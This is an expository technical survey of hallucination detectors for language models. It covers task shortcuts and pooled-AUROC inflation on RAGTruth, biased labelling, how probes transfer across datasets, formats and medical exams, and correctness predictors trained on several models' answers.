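The prompts set three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarising news articles, and data-to-text writing. In data-to-text writing, the model describes a business from a JSON record with fields such as outdoor seating and Wi-Fi. This task produces far more errors than the other two. The table gives the share of responses that contain hallucinations. It includes responses from LLaMA-3 8B, which other researchers added later.

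| Task | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-3 8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text writing | 86% | 95% | 88% | 28% |
| Question answering | 52% | 40% | 52% | 4% |
| Summarisation | 46% | 31% | 22% | 8% |

### A rule that looks only at the task

ReDeEP was the leading detector on RAGTruth. It is based on the assumption that a model hallucinates when it neglects the material in the prompt and relies on what it learned in training. ReDeEP measures how strongly the model's copying heads (the parts that copy text from the prompt) attend to that material, and how much the feed-forward layers change the model's internal representation. Weak attention and large changes give a high error score. One version scores individual tokens, and the other scores longer chunks of text.

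Dubanowska and colleagues compared ReDeEP with a rule that flags every data-to-text output and nothing else. The comparison included semantic entropy probes and SAPLMA, a 2023 classifier trained on a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. These are AUROCs on the whole RAGTruth test set:

| Detector | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all data-to-text outputs | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
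| Semantic entropy probe | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| SAPLMA | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP (tokens) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| ReDeEP (chunks) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The rule doesn't use the response at all, yet no detector beat it by more than 0.04. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to recognise the JSON prompts from LLaMA-2 7B's last-layer activations, and its AUROC was 1.0. Any detector that uses those activations could therefore rely on the same shortcut. This doesn't prove that a particular detector does, so the scores within each task matter.

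### How pooling inflates AUROC

Suppose a benchmark has 100 outputs from each of two tasks, with error rates of 90% and 30%. A detector gives every output from the first task a score of 1 and every output from the second a score of 0. The 120 wrong and 80 correct outputs form 9,600 pairs:

| Wrong output | Correct output | Pairs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | Second task | 6,300 | Right |
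| Second task | First task | 300 | Wrong |
| Same task as the correct output | Same task as the wrong output | 3,000 | Tied |

With ties counted as half, the pooled AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.81, compared with 0.5 within either task. A detector that can't distinguish the tasks but ranks errors above correct outputs 70% of the time, whichever tasks they come from, has a pooled AUROC of only 0.70. The benchmark would therefore rank it below the first detector, which only identifies the task.

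*LUMINA* (2025) reports that RAGTruth's test set has 2,700 outputs, or 450 for each of the six original models. LLaMA-2 7B's error rates in this set are about 82% for data-to-text writing, 35% for question answering and 34% for summarisation, an even wider gap between tasks than in the first table. Only 27% of the pairs of wrong and correct outputs come from the same task. The published scores imply that ReDeEP correctly ordered about 80% of the pairs from different tasks and about 55% of the pairs from the same task, compared with 79% and 50% for the simple rule.

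ReDeEP's AUROCs for each task were:

| Task | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text writing | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Question answering | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Summarisation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| All three pooled | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

In every column, the pooled score is higher than the score on any single task. A plain logistic regression on LLaMA-2 7B's activations had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.69 on the three tasks, so the activations do contain some information about errors. But the regression's pooled AUROC was 0.80, which makes it look much better than it is on any of the tasks. The problem is the pooling rather than the dataset, whose creators reported their results task by task.

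### Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD

To test transfer, Dubanowska and colleagues applied detectors fitted on RAGTruth to LLaMA-2 7B's answers to SQuAD questions. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. One of the detectors used features from sparse autoencoders instead of raw activations. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | Fitted and tested on RAGTruth | Fitted and tested on SQuAD | Fitted on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
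|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | not reported | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The middle column shows that the first three detectors could find some errors on SQuAD after training on SQuAD, so their failure after training on RAGTruth can't be explained by SQuAD's errors being undetectable. ReDeEP did no better in the ordinary SQuAD test, so its low SQuAD score after transfer isn't evidence that transfer failed. Transfer did lower its performance on Dolly, another dataset with source material in the prompt. With LLaMA-3 8B, its AUROC there was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

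The drop for the first three detectors may be partly due to how AUROC was calculated. In transfer tests between RAGTruth's tasks, the detector with sparse autoencoder features often flagged every output, and its AUROC was then exactly 0.5. AUROC shouldn't depend on the threshold, so Dubanowska and colleagues probably computed it from yes-or-no decisions instead of the underlying scores. The figures for the logistic regression and random forest fit the same pattern. An AUROC computed that way could be at chance even for a probe that still ranks answers well but has the wrong threshold. SAPLMA's AUROC also fell, though its figures don't have this pattern.

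The two datasets also define errors differently. A RAGTruth error is an unsupported statement, often inside a long response, while a SQuAD error is a short answer that doesn't match the reference. A detector trained on one kind of error will probably do somewhat worse at finding the other.

Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that every method they considered "performs no better than random out-of-distribution". There were a few exceptions when they trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. SAPLMA trained on summaries had an AUROC of 0.65 on LLaMA-2 7B's data-to-text outputs, and a random forest trained on LLaMA-3 8B's data-to-text outputs reached 0.63 on question answering. Most of the other scores were close to 0.5, the level of chance.

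### Twenty-two detectors on six datasets

Some benchmarks contain a cruder shortcut in the wording of the answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets, four of which put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu computed a score from the wording of the two answers alone, without access to the model. This score's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval (general questions), 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

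They also built a detector called DRIFT, a logistic regression on the changes in a model's activations between four of its upper layers. DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval in its usual format, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same benchmark.

The other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench (questions from several fields), don't put the answers in the prompt. The table gives AUROCs with Llama 3.3 70B on these two and on TruthfulQA, where the wording control was weakest.

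| Detector | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording control | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Variance of activations over ten samples | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only SAPLMA and DRIFT, including a simpler variant of DRIFT, were consistently above chance on TruthfulQA and HaluBench across all twelve models they tested. SAPLMA averaged 0.71 and DRIFT 0.67 on TruthfulQA, and both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench.

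The paper's results table weakens parts of this account. The text reports about 0.50 for the wording control on HaluBench, but the table gives 0.77, so wording may explain some of the success there. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT beat the control by only 0.04, less than the 0.05 margin that Hussain and Kantarcioglu require. They also write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table gives 0.78 for the variance of activations.

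The high scores don't contradict the 2025 conclusion about transfer, because SAPLMA and DRIFT were trained and tested on the same dataset. *PARALLAX* includes a separate transfer test, in which DRIFT was trained on one dataset and tested on another. Of the 30 combinations, 21 had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55. The best, from HaluEval to HaluBench, reached 0.725, which is an exception to the claim that nothing transfers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute it to a shared format, but they classify the two datasets' formats as different. On HaluBench, three other combinations scored between 0.31 and 0.35, which means DRIFT tended to rate correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated than actual hallucinations.

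The two studies also report different results on RAGTruth itself. Simple probes scored 0.64 to 0.69 within its tasks in the 2025 study, while SAPLMA and DRIFT were at chance in *PARALLAX*. One possible reason is that RAGTruth's human labels apply to responses from its six original models, which don't include Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's activations may carry little information about whether another model's response is wrong. *PARALLAX* also describes its sample of 500 outputs as news and question answering. If that sample has no data-to-text outputs, the detectors couldn't have used the shortcut.

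### Answer length and faulty labels

A detector can also appear to work because its score and the correctness labels share a bias. The usual example is length. Error scores based on the probability of the whole answer rise with length, and many automatic labelling methods are also more likely to mark long answers wrong.

Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 40 of each are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. But if the labelling method marks half of the correct long answers as wrong, 30 long answers and 10 short ones count as errors, and the AUROC of length rises to 0.71. If the same number of labelling mistakes were split evenly between short and long answers, the AUROC would stay at 0.5.

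Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that random labelling errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method, but that errors correlated with a detector's score can raise or lower its measured AUROC. They also evaluated eight confidence methods with seven ways of labelling answers, on four datasets and with four models. Answer length alone was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when another language model judged the answers. The model judges also agreed best with human labels on a set of 450 answers.

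Word overlap is a poor test of correctness even apart from length. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, allowing gaps, and combines the fraction of each that the sequence makes up. Researchers often count a score above 0.3 as correct. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong. The answer "Sydney is the capital of Australia" scores 0.83 against the reference "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and counts as correct.

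Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, evaluated the same detectors with both kinds of label. These are AUROCs for Mistral 7B on a set of search queries:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Model-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (a measure of how varied the activations are) | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| EigenScore (consistency of activations across samples) | 0.87 | 0.67 |
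| Perplexity (based on average token probability) | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy was the worst of these four with one set of labels and the best with the other. The effect of changing labels depends on the model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, perplexity did better with the judge's labels (0.79) than with ROUGE-L's (0.73). Janiak and colleagues also had people assess 200 answers, including many on which the two labelling methods disagreed. The judge agreed with the human assessments far more often than ROUGE-L did.

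A detector trained on biased labels may learn the bias, which can make it seem to transfer better than it does. A detector that has learned to flag long answers will look good on a second dataset labelled the same way, but will fail once people check the answers. A model judge can also introduce its own biases. Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model both as the judge and as part of the detector, because the judge and the detector may then make the same mistakes.

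### What a sound transfer test needs

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these problems by giving 16 detectors the same prompts, answers, labels and data splits, so differences between detectors can't come from different answers or labelling methods. The benchmark covers 17 datasets, including mathematics, code and tool use. Each tested model writes its own answers, and GPT-4o-mini labels them against references.

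OpenHalDet doesn't test transfer, however, because each trained detector is trained and tested on the same dataset. Even so, results varied widely. With Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.93 on tool use and 0.61 on a set of Python problems. Semantic entropy probes averaged 0.78 across the datasets with that model but 0.62 with Qwen3 8B. A low score on a new task may therefore mean that the task is hard for the detector even when it has been trained on that task. The fair comparison is with the same kind of detector trained on the target task, as in the SQuAD test.

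Evaluations should also report results for each task separately. In OpenHalDet, SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on RAGTruth, and another detector reached 0.84, far above the scores in *PARALLAX*. But Li and colleagues pool RAGTruth's tasks, so these scores may again partly reflect detectors recognising the task instead of the error. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple linear probes and with naive rules based on features of the training data. The simplest such rules use only the task or only the length of the answer.

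Researchers must fix everything about the detector before they see the target's labels, including the layer it reads, its settings, its threshold and the direction of its score. OpenHalDet chooses the direction on the test set, so an AUROC of 0.31 would appear as 0.69. In a transfer test, this would turn DRIFT's worst failures into some of its best results. Choosing the direction this way also inflates the AUROC of useless detectors when the test set is small. On OpenHalDet's 33 test outputs from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a detector that guessed at random would average an AUROC of about 0.59.

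Small test sets give imprecise AUROC estimates. For Llama 3.2 3B, the 95% interval for SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.84 on 1,964 TriviaQA outputs, 0.68 to 0.82 on 154 from TruthfulQA, and 0.56 to 0.94 on 33 from HumanEval. With 150 outputs, a fall from 0.75 to 0.65 on a new task would be hard to distinguish from random variation. A few hundred labelled outputs per task are a reasonable minimum. People should also check a sample of each task's labels, because an automated judge that is reliable on trivia may not be reliable on summaries or code.

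## Which internal signals keep working on a new task

Trained detectors often do no better than chance on a new dataset. It's hard to tell why, because studies of them tend to differ in their inputs, training data, prompts and labels. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, changed one choice at a time. They trained the same simple probe on each of 19 signals, then tested each version on held-out answers from its training dataset, on other datasets with the same answer format, and on datasets with a different format.

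### Nineteen signals in four groups

Each signal is a list of numbers that describes how the model produced one answer. Some come from hidden states, the activations that a layer outputs for each token. Others come from attention heads, the components that set how much each earlier token influences the current one. The table gives the length of each list for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

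| Group | Signal | Numbers per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Final layer, last token | 4,096 |
| | Mean over all tokens and layers | 4,096 |
| | Mean over tokens, with the layers kept separate | 151,552 |
| | Two scores for how the state moves from layer to layer | 1 each |
| | Two scores for dispersion across layers | 1 each |
| | Distance from the hidden states of correct training answers | 37 |
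| Output probabilities | Top probability, entropy, perplexity and energy | 1 each |
| | Ten highest token probabilities | 10 |
| Attention | Attention to the two previous tokens, for every head | 2,304 |
| | Lookback ratio, for every head | 1,152 |
| Combinations | Ten highest probabilities at every layer | 360 |
| | Attention to previous tokens, plus top probability | 2,305 |
| | Distance from correct answers, plus top probability | 38 |
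| | Internal variance (both dispersion scores, plus entropy) | 3 |

The lookback ratio compares a head's average attention to the question's tokens with its average attention to the answer's tokens so far. If these averages are 0.02 and 0.06, the ratio is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06) = 0.25.

The dispersion scores measure how much the hidden states differ between layers. For circular variance, Srey and colleagues scale each layer's average hidden state to length 1, average the results over the layers, and subtract the length of that average from 1. The score is 0 if every layer's state points in the same direction, and 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 for two states at right angles. The other score, the covariance determinant, is larger when the layers' states vary more independently of one another.

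Srey and colleagues get the ten highest token probabilities at each layer by passing the layer's hidden state through the model's output step, as if that layer were the last.

### Seven datasets in three formats

The short-answer datasets were TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (questions about often obscure people and things). BoolQ and StrategyQA had yes-or-no questions, and CommonsenseQA and ARC were multiple-choice. Srey and colleagues used about 1,000 questions from each dataset, 80% for training and 20% for testing. The main comparison covered five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

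For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the model's choice was compared with the reference. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the short answers. In a check of 100 answers per dataset, it agreed with a person on 94% to 98% of them. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, agreed on only 55% of the SciQ answers. Probes trained on the judge's labels also had higher AUROCs than probes trained on word-overlap labels. This extends earlier findings about faulty labels to many kinds of signal.

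### Which signals won, and where

The first two results columns average over all five models. The transfer columns are for Qwen3-8B only, so small differences between the two sets of columns mean little.

| Signal | AUROC, same dataset | ECE, same dataset | AUROC, same format | AUROC, other format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean hidden state | 0.828 | 0.227 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.208 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
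| Last hidden state | 0.819 | 0.216 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Attention to previous tokens | 0.812 | 0.216 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Ten highest probabilities, every layer | 0.765 | 0.200 | 0.676 | 0.554 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.154 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest probabilities | 0.753 | 0.185 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Entropy | 0.583 | 0.326 | 0.389 | 0.421 |
| Covariance determinant | 0.529 | 0.298 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

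Raw hidden states and attention ranked answers best on the original dataset. They lost little on other datasets with the same format, but most of their advantage disappeared on a different format. There, the lookback ratio, which had been the best signal, was barely above chance. Internal variance, which uses only three numbers, scored about 0.07 below the mean hidden state on the original dataset but about 0.11 above it on the different format.

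Srey and colleagues conclude that compact, structured signals are more robust under transfer. Their table clearly supports this for internal variance, but not for compact signals in general. On a new format, the score for the ten highest probabilities fell by about 0.17, almost as much as the score for the mean hidden state, and ended up lower. When the researchers repeated the transfer test with Gemma-3-12B, the ranking of the signals changed substantially, although hidden states and attention again lost much of their advantage.

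The odd figures for entropy and the covariance determinant arise because a linear probe with one input can only rank answers by rising or falling score. If it learns the wrong direction, an AUROC of 0.7 becomes 0.3. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders, so they warn against reading the covariance determinant's higher scores after transfer as a real improvement.

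ECE was high even without transfer. The lowest value was 0.154, for internal variance, so the probes' raw outputs would need recalibration before use as probabilities. Srey and colleagues show ECE under transfer only in charts. They report that it did not always change with AUROC and that some compact signals stayed comparatively well calibrated.

### Why a short list leaves less room to learn the dataset

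Hidden states encode the topic of the question, so a probe trained on them can learn a shortcut such as flagging every answer about sport. Entropy and two dispersion scores contain very little information about the topic, so a probe trained only on these three numbers can hardly learn such a shortcut.

The number of weights also affects how well a probe transfers. A linear classifier with at least as many weights as training examples can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. With 4,096 weights and about 800 training answers, many different probes fit the data equally well, and the labels don't determine which of them would also work on a new task. A probe with three weights can fit the data in far fewer ways. Stopping training early, as Srey and colleagues did, limits overfitting but still doesn't identify which probe would transfer.

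Using only a few signals helps less if they are chosen using labels from the source task. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the few directions in a model's hidden states that best separate correct answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, detection was best with 2 to 8 directions in all 11 models and got worse with more. For GPT-2, AUROC fell from 0.758 with three directions to 0.621 with 32. But when they applied probes using just five directions from TruthfulQA to SciQ, CommonsenseQA and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Those directions had been chosen using TruthfulQA's labels, whereas entropy and the dispersion scores have fixed formulas that don't depend on any dataset.

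Probes fitted on each new dataset worked well there, so each dataset did contain a usable signal, but it pointed in a different direction. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08, and probes fitted on TruthfulQA scored only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval. A probe fitted on HaluEval scored 0.99, although it may have learned the shortcut that Hussain and Kantarcioglu found in the wording of HaluEval's answers.

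Training a probe on several datasets at once is one remedy. A direction that predicts errors on only one of those datasets is less useful to such a probe. When Cho and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested on one left out, average AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B. The gain was at most 0.05 for the three GPT-2 models. Those models were smaller and were not instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The models judged answers supplied by the datasets rather than their own.

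Compact signals may also lose little performance on the original dataset. In *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) scored patterns of agreement between layers in a single run of the model. For each of three models, their method's average AUPRC (another measure of ranking) across datasets was within 1.8 points of that of full probes on the source data.

### Larger probes, more labels and longer answers

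Srey and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with two larger ones, a network with 32 hidden units and a small convolutional network. On the source dataset, these improved results for weak signals but added little for hidden states or attention. On new datasets, they generally did worse than the linear probe. Similarly, the more flexible versions of quantile-adaptive scaling did slightly worse on corrupted images.

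AUROC rose quickly with the number of labelled answers, reached a useful level at around 128 to 256, and improved only modestly after that. But this test used answers from the source dataset, so it shows how many labels a new probe needs on a task, not how many source labels would make a probe transfer.

How well a probe transfers also depends on which layer and tokens it uses. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes under progressively larger shifts and found that middle layers generalised better than the final layer, and that combining all the tokens of an answer worked better than using one. These choices often made almost no difference on the source data, so a developer who tunes a probe there wouldn't discover which ones transfer better. The results for Qwen3-8B fit this pattern. The mean hidden state, which averages over layers and tokens, outperformed the last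 hidden state by only 0.005 on another dataset of the same format, but by 0.036 on a different format.

Asking the model to reason before answering also changed how well the probes worked. On multiple-choice questions, the probes did worst when the model first wrote one sentence of reasoning. Longer reasoning recovered part of the lost performance, and occasionally all of it. Srey and colleagues suggest that a single sentence adds stock phrases with little information about correctness. But with Gemma on competition mathematics, reasoning improved both the model's accuracy and the probes' performance. They recommend direct answers by default, but a probe trained on direct answers may receive quite different signals once users ask for explanations.

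### Claims from texts about 500 entities

In a harder test, Srey and colleagues asked three models to write texts about 500 people, places, events and works. Gemini split the texts into about 19,000 individual claims, such as the year of a film, and GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each was correct. The probes were trained only on short answers, about 7,000 of them pooled from the seven benchmarks.

The baselines include other probes trained on claims from one set of biographies, and scores that need no training. The table gives average AUROCs for the other eight categories of text, including a second set of biographies.

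| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the benchmarks** | | | |
| Last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.622 |
| Ten highest probabilities, every layer | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Internal variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| **Trained on biographies** | | | |
| Last hidden state | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Internal variance | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.661 |
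| **No training** | | | |
| Entropy | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Energy | 0.684 | 0.627 | 0.616 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

No class of method was consistently best. Standard errors are about 0.01, so most of the leading scores for each model are too close to tell apart. Some combinations were no better than guessing. For example, the lookback ratio with Gemma scored 0.44 on claims about events.

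The benchmark-trained probe did no better on any of the three models than entropy alone, which is one of the three inputs to internal variance. This weakens Srey and colleagues' case for such probes as a practical starting point for people who have no labels from the new task. They could use entropy directly, at least for this kind of text.

Labels from the target task helped mainly on that task. A probe trained on Qwen's last hidden state with 256 labelled biography claims had an AUROC of 0.78 on further claims from the same set and 0.62 on average elsewhere. Part of this gap may come from the labelling, because the judge had reference documents for the training biographies but not for the other categories. It marked 33% of Qwen's claims as correct in the training set and 67% in the second set of biographies, which used almost the same prompts, so "wrong" probably meant something different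 in the two sets.

### From recalling facts to mathematics

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested transfer between factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics, using three datasets per domain and five open models. Both of Kale's methods estimate confidence from the hidden state before the model starts to answer. One is an ordinary probe trained on correctness. The other learns to reproduce the output of a separate probe that uses the hidden state after the model has answered. This distilled version can therefore learn from graded confidences instead of only right-or-wrong labels.

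The table gives average ECEs with 500 training examples.

| Where the probe was used | Ordinary probe | Distilled probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.225 | 0.186 |
| Another dataset in the same domain | 0.306 | 0.273 |
| Another domain | 0.601 | 0.561 |

Distillation helped within a domain, but across domains neither method was consistently better. Extra source labels also helped only within a domain. Going from 25 to 500 examples lowered the ordinary probe's ECE from 0.407 to 0.306 on new datasets in the same domain, while across domains it went from 0.567 to 0.601.

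A constant confidence of 0.5 would have an ECE of at most 0.15 on these datasets, because Kale balanced them so that between 35% and 65% of the answers were right. Even the distilled probe on its own dataset did worse than that, although, unlike a constant, the probe can rank answers. An ECE near 0.6 requires confidences that are mostly extreme and wrong, such as values close to 1 on a task where 40% of the answers are right. One possible cause is that hidden states from a new domain lie far outside the range of the training data, which pushes the probe's output to an extreme.

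Kale reports no AUROCs for transfer, so it isn't clear whether these probes would need retraining or only recalibration.

### Medical questions in a new style, specialty or exam

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) studied three of these differences separately. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset based on US medical licensing exams, and paired each with its correct answer and with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical shorthand and casual internet language.

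Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters were asked whether each answer was correct, and linear probes were trained on the hidden state at the end of the question. The average AUROC on textbook prose was 0.775.

| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Exam: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

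Clinical shorthand was the hardest style for every model. Training on a mix of all four styles raised AUROC by 0.061 on the three new styles and lowered it by at most 0.03 on textbook prose. The difference between the drop from a new style and the drop from a new exam is less certain than it appears in the table, because Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each style using that style's test set but kept the layer fixed for the new exams. Across three ways of choosing the layer, the average drop for style ranged from 0.080 to 0.160. A change of style may therefore lower AUROC as much as the move to MMLU does, though not as much as the move to MedMCQA.

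Mishra and colleagues had 100 MedMCQA questions rewritten in the style of MedQA, with the same answers, and the AUROC went from 0.561 to 0.559, so the question format doesn't explain the failure on MedMCQA. The specialty and style effects together didn't account for the full drop either. By elimination, they suspect the way the exam's wrong options are written, but they didn't test this. A probe that has learned what implausible options look like in one exam could easily fail on another with subtler ones.

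All three studies found that probes transfer best between similar tasks, and that larger probes help little or do harm. On the medical questions, a network with 128 hidden units raised AUROC by only 0.037. In Kale's study, a one-layer network had an ECE of 0.331 on factual questions from its own dataset, compared with 0.104 for logistic regression. Kale also found that the benefit of extra labels levelled off at 300 to 400, a little later than in Srey and colleagues' tests.

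Calibration was also poor in all three. The medical probes had an average ECE of 0.341 before Platt scaling and 0.135 after. With only about 100 answers per test, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance, so Platt scaling may have removed most of the real error. But the scaling needed labelled answers, and the best threshold for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles.

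Probes can transfer poorly even between datasets with the same format. Srey and colleagues' hidden-state probes lost only about 0.03 between such datasets, but the medical probes lost 0.21 between two multiple-choice exams on the same subject.

Asking the model whether an answer is correct was a strong alternative on the medical questions. The resulting probability of "Yes" ranked answers about as well as the probe for the two larger models, and lost less when the style changed (0.063 compared with 0.095). Cho and colleagues found similar results with Qwen2-7B on three datasets of ordinary questions, where this probability had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 and their internal score had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA's misconceptions, the probability's AUROC fell to 0.48, while the internal score's reached 0.93. But the internal score relied on TruthfulQA's own labels, which a user facing a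 new set of misconceptions wouldn't have.

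## Error detectors applied to other models and languages

An error detector may learn how one model goes wrong, or it may learn patterns in questions and answers that hold for any model. In the second case, developers could train it on one model's graded answers and use it on another's. A probe's weights fit only one model's activations, but developers can still apply the probe to another model's answers by feeding those answers to the first model.

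### One detector for eight models

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether a given answer is right. Eight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B itself, wrote free-form answers to the same MMLU questions. A judge model graded the responses against the correct answers, which gave about 10,000 training examples per model.

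The detector takes as input the question, the answer, and the name of the model that gave it. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the answer is right. Xiao and colleagues trained it with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They also trained eight specialised detectors, each on one model's answers.

The general detector had a higher AUROC than the specialised one for all eight models, averaging 0.866 against 0.825. Both were well calibrated, with average ECEs of 0.024 and 0.026. But the general detector had eight times as much training data. When Xiao and colleagues let both kinds train until they began to overfit, the AUROC gap for Llama 3.1 8B's answers shrank from 0.033 to 0.018.

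To find out what the detectors rely on, they removed parts of the input. These are AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B's answers:

| Input | Specialised detector | General detector |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full answer | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone is informative because some questions are hard for most models. The model's name matters little, since removing it lowered the AUROC of the general detector that sees the chosen option only from 0.852 to 0.847. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain from the full answer to its phrasing, but full answers often include reasoning, and the gain may come from the detector checking that reasoning.

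### Models judging their own answers

Training on other models' answers would be a disadvantage if each model had information about its own errors that other models lacked. Xiao and colleagues tested this by having five models, without further training, judge their own and one another's answers. On average, the models did no better on their own answers (AUROC 0.685) than on those of other models (0.694). Qwen3-8B judged every model's answers best, and its lowest AUROC, 0.794, was on its own answers.

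They then fine-tuned two large models as judges, with and without access to the answers. The AUROCs were:

| Judge | Llama 3 70B's answers | Qwen2.5 72B's answers | Llama, answers hidden | Qwen, answers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.788 | 0.784 | 0.747 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.875 | 0.838 | 0.753 | 0.763 |

Qwen judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did, but this advantage almost disappeared when the answers were hidden. Xiao and colleagues attribute the advantage to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama 78.3%. With the answers hidden, Qwen's lead over Llama was larger when predicting Qwen's performance (0.031) than when predicting Llama's (0.006). The difference could reflect a small advantage in predicting its own performance, or chance.

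The experiments don't rule out other kinds of private information. For example, sampling ten answers from a model gives evidence of its uncertainty that a judge can't get from reading one finished answer. But without training, a model can be a poor judge of its own answers. Llama 3 70B judged its own with an AUROC of 0.584 and an ECE of 0.200, compared with 0.849 and 0.025 for the much smaller general detector.

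### Unseen models and an unseen dataset

Xiao and colleagues tested the general detector on two models outside the original eight, and on answers to TriviaQA questions. Each specialised detector in this table was trained and tested on the same model and dataset.

| Answers | Specialised: AUROC | Specialised: ECE | General: AUROC | General: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 0.853 | 0.026 | 0.876 | 0.017 |
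| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 0.876 | 0.022 | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 | 0.896 | 0.105 |

The detector's ranking transferred to the new models and the new dataset, but its calibration transferred only to the new models. Recalibrating with a smooth curve, fitted on 5% of the TriviaQA data (roughly 700 graded answers), lowered the ECE from 0.105 to 0.031 and left the AUROC at 0.896, without retraining the detector.

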